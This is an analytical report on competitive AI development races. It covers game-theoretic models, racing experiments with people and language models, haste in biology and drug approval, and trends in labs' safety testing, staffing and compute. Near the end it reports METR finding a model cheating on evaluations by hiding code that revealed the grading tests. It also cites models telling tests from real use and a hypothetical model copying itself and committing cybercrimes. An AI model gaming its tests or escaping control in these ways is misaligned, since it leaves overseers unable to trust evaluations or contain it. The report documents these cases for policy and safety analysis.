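4. If the prize makes up a share π of everything the labs stand to gain, that loss equals κ(N − 1)π/N of the lab's expected payoff.

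The lab stops speeding up when V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half. The first term is then 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, which add up to about 8.3 percent. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if it would cut the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the month for a cut of only 0.0025.

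| | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
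| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI scenarios. He then chose κ so that three racing labs would devote half of their compute to research. The row for three labs is therefore an assumption, and the other rows show what follows if it is right. The row for four labs is also unrealistic in one respect, because labs that use 95 percent of their compute for research and 5 percent for safety have none left to serve customers, whose payments real labs need to buy chips.

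Gan's comparison shows that the contest and the shared hazard reinforce each other. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 12 percent. If each lab instead counts the whole hazard of its own research but still competes for the prize, the probability falls to 33 percent. The common rule removes both problems. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes the contest first, and 39 percent if Gan removes the shared hazard first.

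The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. If the probability of disaster at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 percent, but a racing lab would accept a month's delay to cut the hazard by 1.7 percent. Below about 12 percent, no positive κ fits, because impatience and the shared hazard are enough to push labs past the assumed research share. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. These estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but people who share them should put less weight on the contest than Gan's main scenario does.

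More safety work does not remove labs' reason to hurry. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by raising research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of disaster falls only to 54 percent. He concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, does not remove that reason either.

Restraint by one lab also achieves little. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of disaster falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to caution, since in their model its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing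 down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs. The threshold is 3 for three labs and 15 for five, so rivals are more likely to speed up instead when there are more labs.

### Publishing everything at once

Gan finds that full and immediate publication of capability research would slow labs as much as a common rule. All labs would then work from one shared frontier, so speed would no longer improve any lab's chance of winning. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so its share of the hazard would equal its share of the time saved. Both parts of the extra pressure would disappear, and the condition would again be V = r.

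Real publication falls short of this in three ways. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and one that keeps some of its research private still has the same reason to rush that part. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

Gan also treats the hazard as misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Publishing everything could help criminals and terrorists as well as competing labs, a risk his model does not estimate. His result therefore supports sharing some findings more quickly, but only weakly supports releasing every dangerous capability.

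### Two firms that can change speed

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep it. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead lets two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, below 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm that "paces" moves at g and takes no risk.

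A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's development lowers it at a smaller rate, β. Suppose that at full speed α is 40 percent a year and β is 30 percent, and that a firm that paces develops at half speed (g = 1/2). Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow at 10 percent a year. If both pace, profits grow at 5 percent. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, or (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 20 points, or (1 − g)α.

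These two numbers divide the possibilities into three zones:

- If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, both firms race. Even an agreement to pace would not last, because each firm earns more by racing.
- Between 5 and 20 percent, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race for ever. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 20 percent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races, and pacing remains an equilibrium.

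Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 2 and 8 percent, and a hazard of 10 percent moves from the middle zone to the top one. But a late start can still prevent pacing, because a leader already far ahead of safety research would have to wait so long for it to catch up that the leader does better by continuing to race.

Both firms race even when the risk of a disaster is 4 percent a year, which may seem low but amounts to a 55 percent chance within 20 years. They aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither would prefer that both slow down. They count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, which could also harm billions of people who own no shares in them. Agreements between firms cannot solve that problem, but a government that counted the wider harm could.

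Two executives have described their position as something like the middle zone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recalls that Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers don't commit either company to anything, so they are only weak evidence of what either would do.

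### When rivals cannot see internal models

A lab's best model is often unreleased. In a second version of the game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag's length before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

In the middle zone, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 12 percent a year, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 11 months at a hazard of 6 percent, and about four and a half years at 10 percent. Higher risk makes cheating less attractive because the cheating firm also faces the danger. Below 5 percent, firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag, and above 20 percent they can sustain it whatever the lag.

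These lags seem generous compared with the few months that labs usually keep an AI model to themselves, but the theoretical model probably underestimates the problem. It assumes that an AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. Labs use unreleased models to speed up their research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than the theoretical model allows. An accident could also happen before anyone outside the lab knew the AI model existed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a lab could shorten the lag.

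### Early release and the size of the disaster

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, look at the last step, when two firms must each decide whether to release a system now or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases early learns whether its system is safe and, if it is, keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. Suppose this share is 70 percent, tests catch every fault, the liability for an unsafe system equals one period's profit from a safe one, and the two systems' risks have a correlation of 0.5. If each system has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, both firms release early, although both would earn more by waiting. At 55 percent, each releases early only if it expects the other to do the same. At 60 percent, both wait. The pressure to release early is stronger when the systems are more similar, because if one is safe the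 other probably is too, and the firms will have to share the market.

When tests are poor and the systems are very similar, each firm may instead wait for the other to release first, because it can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's. Choi and colleagues conclude that firms then release early less often than would maximize their joint profit. Watching a rival helps only with harms that a firm can stop by withdrawing its system, so it is of little use if the rival's mistake destroys both firms.

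Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making a shared disaster worse does not deter anyone. Suppose a rival is about to release an AI with a 20 percent chance of ruin, in which each side would lose D. A player that releases first, with the same chance of ruin, gains 1 if ruin is avoided, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2D. If it waits, its expected payoff is −0.2D. Releasing is better by 0.8 whatever D is, because the expected loss from ruin is the same either way. If D is 10, the player expects −1.2 from releasing and −2 from waiting, so it releases even though it expects to lose. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens a "suicide region", and finds that it widens as D grows.

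The cancellation holds only if waiting does not make ruin less likely. If releasing first raised the chance of ruin from 20 to 30 percent, the player would compare 0.7 − 0.3D with −0.2D, and would wait if D were above 7. The firms in the fixed-pool example can also make their own AI safer, so the size of the disaster matters to them. If the harm it would do triples, five firms cut its probability from 29 to 17 percent. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing, while the players in their model decide before the race begins, when one side's restraint can still affect the other's choice.

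As remedies, he proposes making whoever releases an unsafe AI liable for the harm to both players (2D), and sharing the prize so that there is less to lose by coming second. Liability can deter a release beforehand, but no court could enforce it after a disaster that killed everyone, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to fear a larger fine. Sharing the prize avoids these problems but, like a windfall clause, depends on trusting the winner.

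### Whether labs should know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found in both of their papers that observing one another helps teams show restraint. These results are compatible because teams use the information differently in the two sets of models.

In the 2013 model, each team decides once and cannot respond to the others. A leader that learns its nearest rival is close behind can use that knowledge only to cut its precautions. In a continuing game, the rival can watch the leader and race in response if it breaks an agreement to pace, and the leader knows this before it decides. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that this threat can sustain permanent pacing if both firms gain more from pacing than from racing.

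*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result without any threat of punishment. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the hazard comes only from developing a more advanced system. At some point the hazard of going further exceeds the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. But if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may wait a long time for the other to follow while the danger keeps growing, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

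Better observation does not always help, because a firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. When firms have little trust in each other, they race to disaster however quickly they can detect a stop. When they have moderate trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint returns once detection is fast enough.

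Labs that release a model every few weeks are much closer to playing a continuing game, so more openness about their progress should usually help them hold back. The danger Armstrong and colleagues describe would return near the end of a race, if one more step could give a lab a lead that no rival could close. Tan expects this too, and finds that verification slows the race during development but makes its last stage less stable. An inspector could reduce the problem by confirming whether a lab had kept to an agreed pace without revealing how close it was to its rivals.

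### Whether fewer labs would be safer

Most of these models favour fewer labs, but the reasons differ, and each reason depends on an assumption about what an extra lab brings.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a new lab adds no resources to the industry, so the same resources are divided among more firms. This fits the founding of Anthropic fairly well, since its first researchers came from OpenAI. It fits xAI less well, since xAI arrived with new money and built its own data centres. In Gan's model, each added lab brings its own computing power, and the race still becomes harder. The value of a month at which labs stop speeding up is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

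That increase partly reflects Gan's assumption that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share, so each lab is responsible for a smaller part of it. If each lab instead has a fixed hazard of its own, his formula gives 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 7.5 for five. Each of five labs may then do less research than each of three. But any of the five could cause a disaster, and the total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

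The number of labs has less effect on risk when labs can observe one another. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about stopping also holds for more than two labs, since each lab that stops knows that the rest will see it and follow. Having more labs could still change when they stop. If labs divide a fixed prize in proportion to their strength, a lab that becomes 1 percent stronger earns about 0.5 percent more when there are two labs and 0.8 percent more when there are five. Five labs would therefore go further before stopping.

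Having only one lab does not solve everything either. Gan's formula for one lab gives V = r, the same as a common rule, but that standard counts only the labs' own losses. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist releases too early if the harm to society divided by the firm's liability is greater than the total benefit of a safe system divided by the firm's profit. For example, if society would lose ten times what the firm would have to pay, and customers gain twice as much as the firm does, the ratios are 10 and 3, so the monopolist would release too early even without competitors.

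The models also assume that all labs are alike or nearly alike, so their results may not hold for an unusually careful newcomer. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some cases, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. OpenAI's founders made a similar argument about their own lab in 2015. But a public project does not have to earn the money for its next chips, so it has less reason to abandon its caution when rivals catch up.

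In Gan's scenario, a merger that reduced the number of labs from three to two would lower the probability of disaster from 75 to 53 percent. A common rule would lower the probability to 6 percent, whether it bound two labs or five. The number of labs may therefore matter most because it affects whether they can agree on such a rule and keep to it. If each lab independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that no rival will cheat is 90 percent for a lab with one rival but only 66 percent for a lab with four.

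## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

Models of AI races assume that competitors will give up some safety for a better chance of winning. Nobody can test this directly by running the same frontier lab with and without rivals. The closest evidence comes from experimental games played by people and language models, and from industries where the effects of competition or time pressure are better documented.

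### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 340 people completed an online game between June 2024 and July 2025. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

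Unsafe development also paid better in each round. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or shared them in a tie, so finishing ahead mattered far more than the round payoffs.

Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option. For a winner who always chose it, the probability was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

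In this game, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe by half a step. Even in the 90 percent group, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The expected payoff is 0.9 × (2.4 + 8 + 100), or about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize.

From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people who took bigger gambles in a separate task would behave differently in the race. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. The difference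 between the groups is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality and other characteristics.

The rival's last move predicted people's choices much better. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. For example, a player who chose unsafe half the time after a safe move would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe move.

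The effect of falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. A player who chose unsafe half the time when level would do so 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind. But when a player had just chosen unsafe, each step of lead was associated with slightly higher odds of another unsafe choice. This may be partly because players who often choose unsafe tend to be ahead. The experiment therefore supports the idea that players take fewer risks when ahead, but only for those who were already playing safe.

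The researchers looked for the effects of the rival's moves and of position only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm these effects. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would act without one. The finding most likely to apply to labs is that people match a rival's risky move, since labs also watch one another closely. But a lab can see a rival's release much more easily than which tests the rival skipped.

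### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe, and how often people did in the first experiment.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
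| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The other two models were Claude Sonnet 5, which chose unsafe in 22 percent of its first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which did so in 33 percent. Opus chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices did not clearly change with the risk. People also varied much more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games followed three of them.

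Two of the models also played in races with more companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the corresponding figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither showed the steady increase in risk that most formal models predict as the number of competitors grows. However, adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions, and each percentage comes from only 30 races.

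In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading or tied (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely depended on its position.

These results are weak evidence about firms, partly because the models faced no real losses, but mainly because the wording of the instructions had such a large effect. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model that Pham and colleagues tested this way. A company's appetite for risk comes from its investors, staff, customers and regulators, and a one-sentence description cannot represent all of those influences.

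It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The seven models above are probably better at this, but a plausible series of moves does not prove that they understood the game.

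### Scientists racing to publish

Better evidence comes from professionals competing for something that matters to their careers. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Finishing second hurts these scientists but is not ruinous. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), second-place projects are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21 percent fewer citations.

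Biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. This let Hill and Stein measure the quality of the work separately from its importance. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts researchers knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

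High-potential projects were about 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams, and biologists finished them sooner but did them less well. Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of publicly funded teams whose task was to map as many proteins as possible. These teams published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other biologists, and had less reason to care about being first. The quality of their work fell less on important proteins than other biologists' work did, which difficulty alone would not explain.

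| High-potential projects compared with low-potential ones | Simple comparison | After subtracting the pattern in the mapping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Time to completion | 2.5 months shorter | More than 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

About three-fifths of the loss in quality therefore remains after the subtraction. Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative, because the mapping teams may have felt some competition too.

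They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Some read that a rival was probably working on the same problem, while others read that probably nobody else was. Those with a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but scored only 3.4 percent lower on an index of planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered.

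The biologists planned to spend a third less time on their projects but to skip very few checks. If AI labs behave the same way, they will cut safety work by less than they shorten their development cycles. However, scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, and actual work on competitive projects in the database was measurably worse.

Hill and Stein provide the strongest evidence here that racing lowers the quality of skilled work. Their evidence applies best to faults in the product itself, since a biologist who hurries produces a less accurate structure, much as a lab that hurries might release a less reliable chatbot. It is weaker evidence about work that protects outsiders but adds nothing to the product. The damage in biology was also repairable, and later teams recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the experiments, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion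 to $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Research on medicines links haste more directly to harm. A 1992 law led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept deadlines for deciding on new drugs in return for fees from drug companies. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues at Harvard examined the effect of these deadlines. According to the trade magazine MM+M, 14 percent of the 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 other drugs.

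Time pressure is a more likely cause of the problems than the difficulty of the drugs. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be more likely to reach the deadline, but drugs that the FDA approved in the months after a deadline had taken even longer, and the Harvard Gazette reports that they were far less likely to need regulators to intervene later. The numbers are small, however, with problems in about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other.

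The FDA disputed the finding. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, CTV News reported. The Harvard researchers rechecked their data and stood by the result. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later found the same pattern using withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts.

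These studies examine a regulator facing a deadline, so they don't show how rivals affect a company. They do support the later steps of the argument about AI, in which less time for checking leads to more harm. They also suggest that time limits on government testing are risky, such as the 30 days in the American order of June 2026. An official with doubts on the last day would face the same pressure as an FDA reviewer, with far less experience of what tends to go wrong.

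### What holds back corner-cutting in medicines and aviation

Drug companies and aircraft makers also gain by reaching the market early, but rules that apply to every competitor limit how far they can trade safety for speed. A drug needs approval before its maker can sell it, and an aircraft design needs a certificate before it can carry passengers.

Safety approval can fail, especially when a regulator relies on the company it supervises. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and American regulators left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators linked both to the same flight-control software, and American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars. The approval process had missed the fault, but the accidents were easy to trace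 to one company, so its competitors had a strong reason to avoid the same mistake.

Liability makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that liability matters more for harm to outsiders, who cannot avoid a dangerous product, than for harm to customers, who can. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the whole risk.

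Insurance can correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 trillion would charge at least $10 billion, and the company would spend $2 billion to avoid that bill. Insurers can also inspect a company, require precautions or refuse to cover it. Trout cites research on environmental damage in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, since someone else pays for its accidents, and insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea.

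Frontier AI has only parts of this system:

| Restraint | Medicines or aviation | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Compulsory, with published requirements | In China, compulsory for public chatbots but mostly about content; in the United States, formally voluntary, with a secret framework focused on hacking |
| Liability | Victims can sue a known manufacturer or airline | Customers can sue over a faulty product, but no lab could pay for a global catastrophe |
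| Insurance | Airlines must insure against injury to passengers | The American order on vetting does not require it, and ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks |
| Tracing accidents | Flight recorders and medical records | Company logs for models that run on a lab's own systems, but little for models that anyone can download |

Approval before sale also does not cover a model that a lab uses only internally. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other computers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. A drug or an aircraft can also hurt people during trials, but regulators set rules for those trials as well.

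Anthropic is now worth many times as much as the company in the example, so even a very large court award would hurt its shareholders. But most of that value depends on future profits, and a disaster would probably destroy much of it just as victims began to claim compensation.

Trout doubts that insurers will fill this gap on their own. He proposes that governments require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. Such an insurer could pay for safety research that benefits all of them, as car insurers do by funding crash tests. The scheme would work best for accidents, because companies cannot buy insurance against harm they cause deliberately.

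### When accidents are rare, delayed or shared

Regulators, courts and insurers learn from past accidents. The Harvard researchers could detect a problem with drug approvals because more than 300 drugs had produced about 20 cases. Severe AI accidents may be too rare for that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released 16 main models in 2025, and at that rate they would release 80 in five years. If each release had a 1 percent chance of causing a severe accident, the chance of no severe accident in those five years would be 45 percent. If each had a 2 percent chance, it would be 20 percent. Five years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence of whether competition had doubled the risk.

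Harm may also appear late. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A frontier lab would replace its main model many times in five years. By the time anyone found a fault in one model, the lab could have used it to help build several others, and the managers who released it might have left.

None of this evidence about haste involves a shared hazard. In the game, only the winner could suffer a setback, and a biologist who publishes poor work risks mainly their own reputation. If people take risks that they bear themselves, they will probably take more when others bear most of the harm. The experiments may therefore understate how much risk labs would take when the hazard is shared, although danger to a manager's own life is a stronger reason for care than a bonus of a few pounds.

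Shared hazards also make insurance harder to provide. An insurer can cover thousands of drivers because they rarely crash on the same day, so premiums from all of them pay for the few accidents that occur. Frontier labs use similar methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs, so one hidden flaw could cause accidents at several of them at once. An insurer that covered all the labs would then face all the claims together, with no unaffected customers to pay for them.

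## What has happened to safety work inside AI companies

Biologists and drug regulators do worse work when they hurry, but only evidence from the labs can show whether AI companies neglect safety. Critics make three claims: that labs do less safety work than they used to, that safety work has grown more slowly than the models' capabilities, and that competition is the cause. One can be true without the others. If a lab goes from using 5 percent of its 1 million chips for safety research to using 3 percent of 3 million, the share falls but the number of chips rises from 50,000 to 90,000.

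The companies publish only part of what outsiders would need to check these claims. The best figures are for the time allowed for testing before a release. Figures for the staff and computing power devoted to safety are scarce. Published safety reports have become long and detailed, but they are hard to interpret.

### Time for testing before a release

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and improving its behaviour before releasing it in March 2023. According to Windows Central, testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into that period.

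The next well-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes a member of the company's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, who admitted that the launch date had "squeezed" the tests and that this was "just not the best way to do it." Three unnamed people told the Washington Post that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. More than 70 outside experts also helped assess the model's risks, so the week of tests was only part of the safety work on GPT-4o.

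In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, including o3 (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One current tester called the practice "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster. It allowed more time in one unusual case later that year, when outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing how it had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

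The most precise recent dates are for GPT-6.2 Astra. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the non-profit, which tests models for biological risks, gives this timetable:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access.
- 30 October: it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- 6 November: OpenAI supplied updated versions that were candidates for launch.
- 13 November: SecureBio delivered its final report.
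- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

SecureBio found a serious fault within the first four days. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and in one of its tests SecureBio asks a model to help evade that screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then provided a version that refused 100 percent. The versions with every safeguard on had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly if someone had bypassed the filters.

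| Model | Release | Time for testing | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | Testing and improving the model |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Some staff and outside groups |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 22 days | One outside tester, from access to release |

These periods measure different things, so the table does not show that testing time fell by seven-eighths between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or that it tripled after GPT-4o. OpenAI's own staff may have started on GPT-6.2 Astra well before SecureBio did. Testers can also reuse their methods when a familiar model is updated, while GPT-4's testers had to invent many of theirs.

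A short test works best for faults that testers already know how to look for. Suppose a new kind of dangerous ability takes 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. Testers would have a 95 percent chance of finding it in six months, a 31 percent chance in 22 days and an 11 percent chance in a week. Better tools have probably reduced the average search time since 2023, but nobody has published an estimate.

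Much less is public about the other two leading labs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, 69 days after the date on the safety report for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes what the model achieved during prerelease testing, and METR assessed the capabilities of Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards, but this doesn't establish how long the safety tests took. If Google gave outside testers 22 days with each of the four Gemini 4 models it released in seven weeks, those periods must have overlapped.

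More time would not fix a test that a model can recognise or cheat on. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. In one task, the model hid in its intermediate answers code revealing the tests METR would use to mark it. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

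### Safety staff

None of the leading labs appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff, and the best-known figures are from 2024. In August of that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the company's roughly 30 AGI safety specialists had left, which would mean about 16 remained. The same month, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. These figures cover only small specialist groups, not the many engineers who build filters, test products or investigate misuse.

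Reorganisations are even harder to interpret. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. It dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In both cases, it moved some of the staff to other teams. A safety researcher who joins a product team may have more influence over a release, or may have to work on the product instead of safety.

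The share of a company's staff who work on safety would be more informative than the number, but calculating it requires an agreed definition of safety work. If an engineer spends half the week training a model to refuse dangerous requests and the other half making its answers more useful, one company could count that person as safety staff and another might not. AI agents now do part of the research, which complicates the count further. The available figures don't show whether safety staff grew or shrank in 2025 and 2026.

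### Computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The promised amount was also fixed at 2023 levels, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI added chips. If a lab's computing power triples every year, 20 percent of the original amount is 0.7 percent of the total after three years.

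No lab has published a comparable share for 2026. But OpenAI reports that it monitors everything its Astra models do in internal use, including their written reasoning, and that this takes significant computing power. This monitoring has probably grown quickly, because the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI quadrupled between mid-August and October.

Absolute spending on safety has therefore almost certainly increased at OpenAI, though its share of total spending may not have. Monitoring grows automatically as agents do more work, but research on how to control a more capable model does not, so a lab can expand monitoring while underfunding that research.

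### Published safety reports

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, faults and safeguards, usually published with the model. In 2025 several companies released models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short report about three weeks later, explaining that the first version was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its safety report in August.

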